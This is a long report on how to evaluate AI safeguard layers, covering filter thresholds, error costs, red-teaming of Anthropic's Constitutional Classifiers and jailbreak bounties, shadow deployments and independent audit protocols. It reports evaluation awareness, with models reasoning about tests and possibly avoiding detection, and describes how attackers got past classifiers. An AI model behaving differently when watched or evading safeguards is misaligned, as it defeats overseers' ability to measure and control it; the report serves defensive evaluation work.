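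A layer that produces a score can catch more harmful prompts just by flagging more prompts, so a fair comparison matches how many benign prompts are flagged. Mishra and colleagues set each monitor to flag as many benign prompts as the model itself refused. At the median across 15 models, the model's own refusals caught 32% of harmful prompts, while Latent Guard caught 23% when it read the activations at the end of the request and 44% when it read them just before the reply.

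A comparison at one matched rate may not hold at others, so it is worth repeating at several rates. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set its monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 opening messages from real chats, then repeated the test at rates from 0.1% to 10%. At every rate, the monitors caught a larger share of the harmful requests that the model refused than of those it answered. The curve for a filter should therefore describe the model and filter together rather than the classifier alone.

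### Limits of the Jev study

The main result depends heavily on the choice of model. On a model that answered only 5% of the harmful prompts, the filter would have far fewer harmful answers to prevent, but it would still block the same 24 safe prompts.

Greedy decoding gave each prompt one fixed answer, so the results don't show what happens when users retry. The researchers also cut answers off at 120 tokens, or roughly 90 words. An answer might have become harmful after that point, and Jev's second check covered only the opening.

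A list of 14 phrases identified the refusals. One of the authors then checked three groups of results by hand:

| Group | Finding |
|---|---|
| 3 safe prompts recorded as refused by the model | 2 refusals, 1 harmless answer |
| 40 random harmful prompts recorded as answered by the model | 34 harmful answers, 6 safe ones |
| 13 answers blocked by the second check | 7 harmful, 6 safe |

If 85% of the recorded answers were harmful, the model's true harmful-answer rate was about 62% rather than the recorded 73.2%. But the 85% comes from a sample of only 40, so the share could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 93%. Nobody checked the replies to the 193 harmful prompts recorded as refused, and some of them may be harmful answers that contained a listed phrase. Phrase matching can also be much less accurate than it was here. Mishra and colleagues audited 135 replies that phrase matching had counted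 as answers to harmful prompts and found that only 13 gave harmful help.

The researchers chose the matched thresholds on the same prompts they used for evaluation, which makes the results look better than they would on new prompts. As a check, they tuned both gates on 60% of the prompts, with refusals of safe prompts capped at 10%, and tested them on the rest. Both gates answered 2.8% of the held-out harmful prompts and refused 14.0% of the safe ones. After tuning, the tiered gate no longer used its second check, so it had become a single gate. The held-out part had 100 safe prompts, so the true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 22%. Chance may explain why refusals exceeded the 10% cap, but a set this small can't be used to set a threshold precisely.

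A threshold that works for one task may fail on another. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested Jev on prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text in a model's input to override its instructions. They chose the wording of Jev's question using separate data, then tested it on 47,611 examples. At the default threshold of 0.5, Jev missed 64.9% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4.8% of benign inputs. A developer who copied the threshold from the harmful-prompt study would have missed most attacks.

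### What a single score hides

Researchers often combine the two kinds of error into one number, which makes layers easy to rank but hides a judgement about how bad each error is. Cognetti and Krishnamachari used macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for harmful and safe prompts. Calculated from their counts, the single gate's macro-F1 is 0.935 at a threshold of 0.90 and 0.940 at 0.50, but the gate refuses nearly seven times as many safe prompts at 0.50. The scores are close because macro-F1 gives no extra weight to either kind of error and the totals are similar, with 51 errors at 0.90 and 44 at 0.50.

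Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced with NVIDIA, ranks guard models by F1 but also plots the share of unsafe content they catch against the share of safe content they allow. It concludes that the right choice depends on how much each type of error harms the product.

A plain average has the same problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) averages attack success and over-refusal into a "trade-off score". One method in its comparison had 5.46% attack success and 75.96% over-refusal, for a score of 40.7%. A method with those two figures swapped would get the same score, although few developers would consider the two methods equally good.

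Explicit weights for each type of error at least let readers see the judgement behind a threshold and change it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) chooses its threshold using weights of 5 for missed attacks, 2 for false alarms on benign prompts that resemble attacks, and 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic. The weight of 50 reflects the aim of almost never flagging ordinary requests.

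Costs can also determine the threshold directly. Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, set the cost of showing an unsafe answer at 1 and the cost of withholding a safe one at λ. If an answer is unsafe with probability p and is worth u to the user, showing it is worth u − p on average, and blocking it costs λ(1 − p). Blocking is better when −λ(1 − p) > u − p, which rearranges to:

p > (u + λ)/(1 + λ)

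If an unsafe answer is 100 times as bad as a wrongful block, λ is 0.01. With u = 0, the system should block anything with more than about a 1% chance of being unsafe. If the answer is worth 0.1 to the user (u = 0.1), the threshold rises to about 11%. The formula works only if the filter's probabilities are accurate for the traffic it sees. Jev's probabilities were inaccurate on prompt injection, where it gave the attacks it missed an average probability of 16%.

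In the Jev figures, the preferred setting changes with the penalty for a harmful answer. Suppose 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful and each wrongful refusal has a penalty of 1. In the table, every answer to a harmful prompt counts as harmful.

| Cost of a harmful answer | Total cost at 0.90 | At 0.765 | At 0.51 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 485 | 625 | 1,108 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 1,464 | 1,313 | 1,462 | 0.765 |
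| 500 | 3,422 | 2,688 | 2,171 | 0.51 |

The best of these three settings changes when a harmful answer is judged about 122 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and again at about 267 times. If 10% of requests were harmful, these changes would happen at about 11 and 24 times. XSTest overstates how often the model would wrongly refuse requests in ordinary use, so these calculations probably make the strict settings look worse than they are.

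A weighted score can even favour a useless system if the test has an unrealistic mix of requests. Lan and colleagues used illustrative penalties of 1 for a wrongful block, 100 for a missed attack and 0.5 for sending an input to a second reviewer. When set to miss no more than 1% of attacks, their three systems had average penalties of 1.35 to 1.39 per input. But 88% of the test inputs were attacks, so blocking every input without review would have had an average penalty of only 0.12.

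### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) argue in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* that any attempt to reduce the risk from harmful content will make a system less useful, slower or more likely to block harmless content. They tested commercial filters, open classifiers and general-purpose language models used as moderators on five sets of attacks and five sets of benign prompts.

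Their results for GPT-4o fit this hypothesis. With a more detailed moderation prompt, its F1 score rose on all five attack sets, from an average of 0.795 to 0.860. It fell on all five benign sets, from an average of 0.967 to 0.959. The drop on the benign sets is larger than it looks because F1 on a set with only benign prompts equals 2a/(1 + a), where a is the share of prompts allowed. If PHTest, one of the five, contains only benign prompts, the drop in its score from 0.975 to 0.962 means that the share of benign prompts blocked rose from 4.9% to 7.3%.

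Other results in the same tables contradict the hypothesis as stated. The enkrypt-api filter scored higher than the guardrailsai filter on all ten sets and was several times faster. Switching from guardrailsai to enkrypt-api would therefore reduce risk without adding false alarms or delay. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which makes enkrypt-api, so an independent test of this pair would be useful. In a comparison that doesn't involve their own product, Gemini 2.0 Flash with the detailed prompt matched or beat OpenAI's moderation service on all ten sets but took longer.

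Kumar and colleagues tested each filter at one setting, so their data don't show how the two kinds of error trade off as the threshold changes. The data support the weaker claim that no filter they tested was best at everything. A better filter might still reduce both kinds of error.

Some models refuse fewer benign prompts than others and also give fewer harmful answers. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models. On OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of benign prompts and answered 0.16% of toxic ones harmfully. The rates for Llama-3-8B were 11.12% and 0.30%. Over-refusal and harmful answers were almost uncorrelated across the models (r = −0.03). Cui and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between refusals of harmful and benign prompts, which seems to conflict with this result. But Al Hasan and Biswas counted a reply as a failure only if its content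 was unsafe, and several of their models almost never failed, which leaves little variation to correlate. Neither correlation shows what happens when a developer makes a single system stricter.

A layer can improve the whole trade-off curve if it uses better information. *Safe responses matter* (2026) reports that a guard for models that handle images refused far fewer benign requests, without detecting fewer attacks, when it assessed the model's output instead of only the input. Changing the model, as safe-completion training does, can also help. Ball and Haupt trained four models to avoid answers that their filter found hard to classify. With the filter in place, average harmfulness scores fell on all four, for example from 0.19 to 0.04 on Qwen2.5-7B. Helpfulness rose significantly on two models and did not change significantly on the others. Aravindan and colleagues' OPIUM also reduced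 both kinds of error on Qwen2.5-7B.

Such improvements may have limits. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, an attacker can write harmful prompts that no efficient filter can tell from benign ones. The proof shows that such models can exist, but it doesn't measure how close today's filters are to the limit.

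To find out whether a new layer moves the curve or only moves along it, the evaluator can use signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the willingness to say yes. Let H be the share of harmful requests the system refuses and F the share of benign ones. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then:

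- d′ = z(H) − z(F) measures how well refusals separate harmful from benign requests.
- c = −½[z(H) + z(F)] measures reluctance to refuse.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applies these measures to 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt. More specific instructions, with a default for uncertain cases, lowered average c from 0.506 to 0.363, while d′ barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41. The prompts mostly made the models readier to refuse: these averages correspond to refusing about 80% of harmful requests instead of 75%, and 5.8% of benign ones instead of 4.6%. The evidence for the three commercial models is weaker because they responded to only 28 to 30 requests per system prompt.

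Jev moved the curve in its own study, raising d′ from about 1.6 for the model alone to between 3.2 and 3.7 with the single gate, depending on the threshold. The value would be the same at every threshold if the scores were bell-shaped with equal spread, as the formula assumes, but real scores may not be. Two layers tested at different thresholds could therefore differ in d′ by 0.5 even if neither is better at recognising harm.

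Measuring both curves avoids this assumption. The evaluator chooses several thresholds for each layer on tuning prompts, runs both layers on the same held-out prompts and compares their harmful-answer rates at similar over-refusal rates. If the new layer gives fewer harmful answers across the whole range that a product might use, by more than chance would explain, it improves the trade-off. If its points fall on the old layer's curve, the developer could have got the same result by changing the old threshold. A system prompt has no threshold, so the evaluator can test several versions of different strictness instead.

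## Tests under attack and on real traffic

A trade-off curve describes how a layer performs on one fixed set of prompts. Attackers can change their prompts after seeing which ones fail, and ordinary users send requests that no test set contains. An evaluator therefore also needs results from live traffic and from people or programs trying to break the system.

### Why fixed prompts overstate protection

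A fixed test measures a filter's average performance, so it can understate how often a persistent attacker succeeds. Suppose attackers can disguise a harmful request in 100 ways, and a filter always catches 98 of them. On a fixed test with equal numbers of each disguise, 2% of the requests get through. But an attacker who tries one disguise after another will eventually find one that works and keep using it, and from then on nearly every request gets through.

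Tuning makes this worse, because developers improve a layer against the attacks they already know. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can overfit to them, and recommend having people attack the layer regularly as well.

In adaptive testing, attackers see the system's replies and revise their attempts. Their results depend on their skill, time, and knowledge of the system. A finding such as "no successful attack" means little unless the evaluator reports these conditions.

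The attackers should also attack the baseline separately, with the same time and rewards. Reusing prompts written to defeat the layer can make the baseline look safer than it is. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, attacks on a Claude model without classifiers succeeded 86% of the time with one set of synthetic prompts, but about 14% of the time with prompts from people who had been attacking a protected system. The researchers suggest that these people had changed the meaning of the forbidden questions to get past the classifiers. The two tests also used different versions of Claude and different grading rules, so the prompts may explain only part of the gap.

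Attackers should test the complete system, because the software around a classifier can fail too. In the same study, a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, which made it look as though one participant had defeated the classifiers.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model writes the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. The 2025 study tested two systems, and its best-known results don't all come from the same one.

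People attacked only the first, a prototype. The study estimates that 183 active participants spent 4,720 hours attacking it, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They sought a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a field. No jailbreak in their 113 reports got answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it far too strict to use.

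The second system refused much less, but the study tested its resistance only with automated attacks. Anthropic reports that it cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4% on 10,000 synthetic prompts. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute. The researchers kept only attacks that worked on a model without safety training, so the 86% does not estimate how often real attackers succeed.

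No single type of attack in the automated test got answers to all ten questions, which the researchers took as a sign that the system also stopped universal jailbreaks. Anthropic then gave the public a week in February 2025 to attack a Claude model protected by classifiers. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, which a five-day contest would have missed.

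The contest was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, Anthropic could respond to suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses.

### What the refusal figures measure

The refusal rates for different versions of the classifiers don't all measure the same thing:

| System | Forbidden topic | Reported figure | What it measures |
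|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | All four kinds of weapon | About 44% | Share of Claude.ai traffic refused |
| Improved 2025 system | Chemical weapons | 0.38 points | Increase in refusals across 5,000 conversations |
| 2025 design, rebuilt for the 2026 study | All four kinds | 0.073% | Share of live queries refused |
| Final 2026 system | All four kinds | 0.05% | Share of live queries flagged, without blocking them |

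With the classifiers, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points across 5,000 conversations, or 19 extra refusals. Anthropic says the increase is not statistically significant, but its error bars treat the two refusal rates as if they came from separate samples. If the classifiers only added 19 blocks to the same set of answers, the paired formula gives a 95% interval of 0.21 to 0.55 points, which excludes zero, so the increase would be statistically significant. The increase in refusals was small on average but much larger for chemistry-related queries.

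In its summary of the 2026 system, Anthropic compares 0.05% with 0.38% and reports an 87% drop. This comparison mixes a per-query rate with a per-conversation rate, and a filter usually blocks a smaller share of queries than of conversations because one conversation can contain many queries. The rebuilt 2025 design, with a rate of 0.073%, is a better comparison and makes the drop about 32%.

The summary also describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as a share of all queries, some of which may have been harmful.

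### The 2026 version

The final 2026 system protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it and made about 198,000 attempts to get answers to eight forbidden questions.

The researchers collected answers from a model without safeguards, and a language model used them to write a scoring rubric for each question, listing the key information. An attack succeeds on a question if its answer earns at least half the points that the unprotected model typically earns. An attack that succeeds on more than five of the eight questions counts as a "high-risk vulnerability". The red-teamers found one after 30 hours of work, and no attack succeeded on all eight questions.

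This scoring avoids counting empty answers as successes, but the cut-off is arbitrary. An attack that scored 5 out of 12 on every question would not count as a success, though it might help someone who already knew the rest. The rubric can also be too generous. In the 2025 study, some of the most successful participants scored points with very long answers, and the researchers thought the scores greatly overstated how useful many of these answers were.

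Attacks that get past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two kinds of attack to ordinary science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. This is another reason to have subject experts check the answers.

The researchers compared four systems:

| System | Serious failures | Red-team queries | Failures per million queries | Live queries refused | Relative computing cost |
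|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The paper claims that the final version uses 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier, which uses the most of the four. Compared with the 2025 design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic estimates that the final version adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model. However, it refuses more live queries than the two-stage version.

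Thresholds also need checking on live traffic. The researchers set the first two systems to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of real chats, but the 2025 design then refused almost twice as many live queries as the exchange classifier.

### Comparing 13 failures with 2

The exchange classifier had less than half as many failures per query as the 2025 design, but the difference rests on only 15 failures. If the two systems were equally robust, each failure would have a 226/(695 + 226), or 24.5%, chance of being one of the exchange classifier's. The expected number would be 3.7, and the probability of two or fewer is:

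0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.25

A difference at least this large in favour of the exchange classifier would arise by chance alone about a quarter of the time. With one failure instead of two, the probability would still be about 11%, too high for the result to be convincing. For the final version, which had one failure in 198,000 queries, the same calculation gives 15%.

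Together, the three newer systems had 8 failures in 993,000 queries. If the newer designs were no better, the probability of so few failures would be about 4.5%, which is somewhat stronger evidence that they are better. But this grouping was not planned in advance, and the calculation treats every query as independent. Red-teamers usually develop one idea over many queries, so several failures may have the same cause. That makes the evidence weaker than these probabilities suggest.

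The tests also used different models. The 2025 design protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to matter little, because the earlier study found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The 2025 design also faced three times as many queries. Dividing by the number of queries adjusts for this, but not for differences in the attackers' skill or persistence. For the last two systems, Anthropic changed half of the questions, gave the red-teamers sample rubrics and raised the top reward to $35,000.

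Results from the bounty programme also depend on who takes part. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

In a fairer comparison, the evaluator would randomly assign attackers to the two systems and keep the underlying model, questions, rewards and time limit the same. The evaluator would then compare how many attackers succeeded and how long they took, counting each person or team once.

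### Shadow deployment

In a shadow deployment, the layer runs on live traffic and records its decisions without acting on them. Cunningham and colleagues ran the final version this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The first stage sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

Live traffic includes the languages, topics and long conversations that users bring to the product, and there is enough of it to measure very low rates. At a flag rate of 0.05%, a sample of 5,000 queries would contain only two or three flags on average, and about 8% of such samples would contain none.

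The flag rate is an upper limit on how much the layer could increase over-refusal. A layer that flags 0.05% of queries can't wrongly block more than 0.05%. The true increase may be lower, because some flags are correct and the model would have refused some of the other flagged queries anyway. To measure it, people have to read a sample of the flagged queries with the model's answers.

Finding missed harm is much harder. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged requests and find nothing harmful, then by the rule of three they can only exclude a harm rate above about 0.1%, or 1,000 per million unflagged requests.

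A shadow deployment can't measure how users would react to a block, because they never see one. Some would reword the question and get another block, while others would give up. Attackers don't see blocks either, so the results don't show how well the layer works once people try to get around it.

The method suits filters better than system prompts or activation steering. With the latter two, the developer can generate a second answer in the background, but the user's next message will still respond to the first answer.

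### Randomised live tests

A randomised live test shows how users react to the layer. The developer randomly assigns users to the system with or without it, then compares how often each group repeats a question, abandons a task or complains. Random assignment should roughly even out other differences between the groups.

Assigning each user to one condition, with or without the layer, is better than assigning each request separately. A user whose request is blocked may write later messages differently, and if those messages go to the system without the layer, the block affects the results for both conditions. The analysis should also treat each user as one unit, since requests from the same person are not independent.

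A layer that blocks very few requests needs a very large test. If users abandon 5% of tasks without the layer and 5.05% with it, detecting the increase with 80% power takes about 3 million tasks in each group, even if the tasks are independent. The test can be much smaller if the layer also runs in the control group, where it flags requests without blocking them. The developer can then compare only the users whose requests the layer flagged, because it should make no difference to the others.

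These measures are indirect. A user may stop asking because the answer was good or because the system was useless, and someone who gets a bad answer may not notice. Reading a sample of conversations from both groups, without knowing which group each came from, helps interpret the numbers.

For serious harms, leaving a comparison group without any protection may be too dangerous. The developer can instead compare the new layer with the current one. This shows whether the new layer is an improvement, but not how much either layer reduces helpfulness compared with no layer.

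### Why most blocks can be mistakes

When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks can be harmless. Suppose 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful, and the filter catches 95% of those 1,000.

| Benign requests blocked | Number of benign requests blocked | Number of harmful requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4,995 | 950 | 16% |
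| 0.05% | 500 | 950 | 66% |

Both filters catch the same harmful requests, but the first blocks ten times as many benign ones. If the first filter caught 99% of harmful requests instead of 95%, the share of its blocks that were correct would rise only from 16.0% to 16.5%.

The share of blocks that are correct also depends on how common harmful requests are. If only 100 of the million requests were harmful, the second filter's share would also be just 16%. In a test set where half the prompts are harmful, nearly all of either filter's blocks would be correct, so the test would not reveal this problem.

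Whether 16% is acceptable depends on what happens after a block. It may be acceptable for preventing a serious harm if the user only has to reword a question, but it would be a poor basis for closing accounts automatically.

The table's 0.05% counts only mistaken blocks, as a share of benign requests, while Anthropic's 0.05% also includes correct flags. Anthropic's rate amounts to 500 flags per million queries, fewer than the 950 harmful requests caught in the example. If Claude's traffic contained 1,000 harmful queries of this kind per million, the system would be missing at least half of them. Such queries may well be much rarer than that, but we can't tell from the flag rate alone.

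### Models that recognise tests

Test results can also mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. According to the overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which the blogger Mowshowitz reproduces in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this "evaluation awareness" than GPT-6 Astra. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

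Few or no visible failures are harder to interpret when a model can reason about its test environment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. METR warns that if later models show far less bad behaviour, they may have learned to avoid detection, and that ordinary pre-release tests can't rule this out.

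These findings mainly concern whether models misbehave without being asked to, but the same problem could affect tests of a control layer. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of harmful requests in real use, but refuses whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 40% of the test prompts, its measured rate is 6%. A developer then adds a long safety prompt that has no effect in real use but makes the test easier to recognise, so the model now recognises 70% of the prompts. The measured rate falls to 3%, so the layer appears to halve the rate of harmful answers, although the rate in real use is still 10%.

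Requests from real users avoid this problem because they are not tests, so shadow deployments and live experiments are especially valuable. Real traffic contains too few harmful requests to replace red-teaming, but it can help check the results. The evaluator can compare the model's refusal rates on benign test prompts and on similar requests from real users. If the rates differ widely, the model may be reacting to the test, and the evaluator can rewrite the test prompts to look more like real conversations.

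## What an outside evaluation requires

A developer can run all of these tests on its own control layer, but it has an interest in the result. It also makes many choices that can affect the result, such as which prompts to use, where to set the threshold and when to stop testing. In an outside evaluation, someone without that interest makes these choices or records them before the test.

### A protocol in nine steps

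Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, recommend that evaluators record a plan before testing begins. The plan names the question, the version of the system, its intended use, the people it affects, the methods and the evidence needed for a conclusion. For a control layer, a suitable protocol has nine steps:

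1. Write down the claim. The developer and the evaluator agree on a specific statement, such as "On this model, the layer lowers the harmful-answer rate and reduces the share of benign requests answered by less than two percentage points." This stops the developer from redefining success after seeing the results. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also proposes building outside assessments on claims that evaluators can verify or falsify.
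2. Freeze the layer and the model. The developer records the exact versions, thresholds and system prompts and leaves them unchanged until the test ends. Otherwise it could repair each weakness as the evaluator finds it, and no single version would have faced the whole test.
3. Provide two endpoints. An endpoint is a network address that accepts a prompt and returns an answer. One endpoint runs the model alone, and the other runs the same model with the layer. If nothing else differs, a change of model version or system prompt can't look like an effect of the layer.
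4. Let the evaluator control the prompts and settings. The developer might otherwise choose topics on which the layer does well, or a temperature that hides failures.
5. Seal the held-out prompts. The evaluator keeps them secret until the developer has frozen the layer, so the developer can't tune the layer to the test.
6. Fix the analysis plan. Before collecting any answers, the evaluator decides how many prompts to use, how to count partial answers and which statistical tests to run. This stops either side from trying several analyses and keeping the most convenient one. Later analyses can still be useful, but Kalkar and colleagues want reports to separate them from the planned ones.
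7. Blind the judges. The people who label the answers don't know which endpoint produced them, so their expectations can't favour the layer.
8. Keep full logs. These record every prompt, answer, label, model version, setting and failed request. Without them, nobody else can check the calculations or notice that some answers are missing.
9. Report failures too. The report describes the harmful answers that got through, the benign requests that the layer blocked and anything the evaluator could not test. Kalkar and colleagues add that "insufficient evidence" should be a valid finding, so that a company can't pass by withholding information.

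A developer could still defeat the protocol by hiring several evaluators and publishing only the best result. With five independent tests at the 5% level, a layer that has no effect on safety has up to a 23% chance of passing at least one. Evaluators can prevent this by announcing each test publicly before it starts and publishing its result whatever the outcome.

### Testing a secret layer

On Manifund, a website where people seek funding for charitable projects, a lone developer asks for money to evaluate an undisclosed "deployment-level intervention". The developer reports consistent effects on several deployed models and wants outsiders to test the method without learning how it works. The developer says it is meant to make models safer and more reliable without requiring larger models, more complex training or extra infrastructure.

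An evaluator would first need a more specific claim that states which harmful answers become rarer, on which models, and with what effect on benign requests. The evaluator can then test the layer as a black box, sending prompts and seeing only the answers. This is enough to measure harm and helpfulness, because both depend on what the system returns, but it leaves several things unknown.

The two endpoints may differ in ways the evaluator can't see. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of harmful requests without its usual safety prompt and 10% with it. If the developer includes that prompt only on the endpoint with the layer, a layer that does nothing will appear to halve the rate. The developer could do this by mistake as easily as on purpose.

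A digital fingerprint of the developer's files doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't show that the endpoint is running those files. Depending on the layer, the evaluator has better options:

- If the underlying model is public, the evaluator can also run it independently. Results that differ from the developer's baseline by more than ordinary reruns do would reveal a problem.
- If the layer is a filter, the developer can provide only the filter. The evaluator generates the answers and asks the filter which ones to block, so the filter can't change anything else.
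- If the evaluator can run the model on its own computers, the developer can supply the layer as a sealed program with no internet connection. The developer then never sees the prompts, though it has to trust the evaluator not to take the program apart.

A remote endpoint could also pass difficult requests to a stronger model, so a black-box test could not confirm the Manifund developer's claim that the method needs no larger model or extra infrastructure. The evaluator would have to run the method on known hardware and measure how much computing power it uses.

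A new version of the layer may also have memorised prompts from earlier tests, because a developer who hosts the endpoints can record every prompt. Each new version therefore needs to be tested on new prompts. Comparing results on old and new prompts of the same style can reveal memorisation. If a layer stops 90% of 200 old requests but only 60% of 200 new ones, the 30-point gap has a margin of error of about 8 points, so it is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

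A black-box test also reveals little about why the system fails. When a harmful answer gets through, the evaluator can't tell whether the layer misclassified the request, never received it or stopped working. When the system refuses a benign request, either the model or the layer may be responsible. The developer can help by returning a code whenever the layer blocks something, which reveals very little about how the layer works. But the evaluator still wouldn't know what causes the layer's effect, and so couldn't use that knowledge to predict whether the effect extends to untested models.

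### What deeper access adds

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguish three levels of access to a model. The same levels are useful for a control layer:

| Level | What the evaluator can see | What it adds to a test of a layer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs only | Changes in harmful answers and over-refusal |
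| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as activations | The filter's score for each request, and which component refused |
| White-box | The weights, architecture, training data and development documents | Whether both endpoints use the same model, whether test prompts were in the training data, and which parts of the layer matter |

Grey-box access can be a good compromise. With a filter's scores, the evaluator can measure the whole trade-off between harmful answers and over-refusal instead of testing one threshold, and the developer doesn't have to reveal how the filter calculates the scores. For activation steering, the evaluator must be able to change the model's activations to try random vectors as placebos.

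The evaluator also needs access to the baseline, which ordinary customers of a commercial model often lack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that its generally released models come with classifiers that check inputs and outputs, while cybersecurity evaluators and some early partners get versions with reduced safeguards. Such a version could serve as a baseline, but some safeguards may remain, and the comparison wouldn't measure their effect. The evaluator therefore has to know exactly which ones remain.

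Evaluators with access to a company's documents and staff can learn things they could not learn from testing endpoints alone. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every deployment. A filter might pass all its tests while the company runs another product without it, and an evaluator who has only the two test endpoints would not find out.

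Even auditors with deep access can be deceived. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to express how much confidence an audit provides. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. They can rule out deception serious enough to matter only at the highest level. The researchers describe level 1 as the peak of current practice, recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and consider levels 3 and 4 infeasible for now. A report on a control layer should therefore say which facts the evaluator checked and which came from the developer.

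### The UK's five steps

In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a process for evaluating misuse safeguards. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* defines these as technical measures that prevent users from getting harmful information or actions from a model, which includes most control layers. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers:

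1. State what the safeguards must achieve, preferably naming the attackers and assumptions considered.
2. Describe the planned safeguards. Some block harmful behaviour, some keep attackers from using the system at all, and others keep these protections effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards work, for example from red-teaming and tests on existing datasets. Outside organisations should collect some of this evidence or assess the developer's own.
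4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can defeat a safeguard that used to work.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write a justification that outsiders can criticise. AISI suggests publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

These steps cover harm much better than helpfulness. They begin with what the safeguards must prevent, and none of them involves measuring over-refusal or the quality of answers, so a system that refused every request could pass all five. A developer can fill this gap by adding a limit on lost helpfulness to the first step and a paired comparison on benign requests to the third.

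AISI later turned to the separate problem of deciding whether a safeguard is good enough for a particular risk. Its paper *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, written with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and other collaborators, describes an example safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. In the example, a hypothetical developer has red-teamers estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. An "uplift model" combines this estimate with information about the model's dangerous abilities and the people who might misuse it to estimate how much real-world misuse the safeguards would prevent.

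As a simplified example, suppose that 100 people a year would use a model without safeguards to cause serious harm. Red-teamers find that getting past the safeguards takes 40 hours, and other evidence suggests that only 5% of those people would persist that long. The expected number falls from 100 to 5. If someone then publishes a jailbreak that takes an hour, and 60% of the original 100 would persist that long, the number rises to 60. The safety case therefore includes continuous monitoring during deployment, for example through rewards for reporting jailbreaks, so that the developer can respond when the estimated risk rises.

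The estimate of how many people would give up is probably much less certain than the 40 hours the red-teamers took, since few attackers report how long they tried. The calculation also leaves out the effect on legitimate users, so two layers that each take 40 hours to defeat would get the same risk estimate even if one blocked ten times as many benign requests.

### Who selects, pays and can silence the evaluator

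An evaluator can design a test and still depend on the company that owns the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation as the freedom to judge methods and results and to report findings without undue influence. The evaluator also needs the means to run and repeat tests, and enough stability to keep testing over time.

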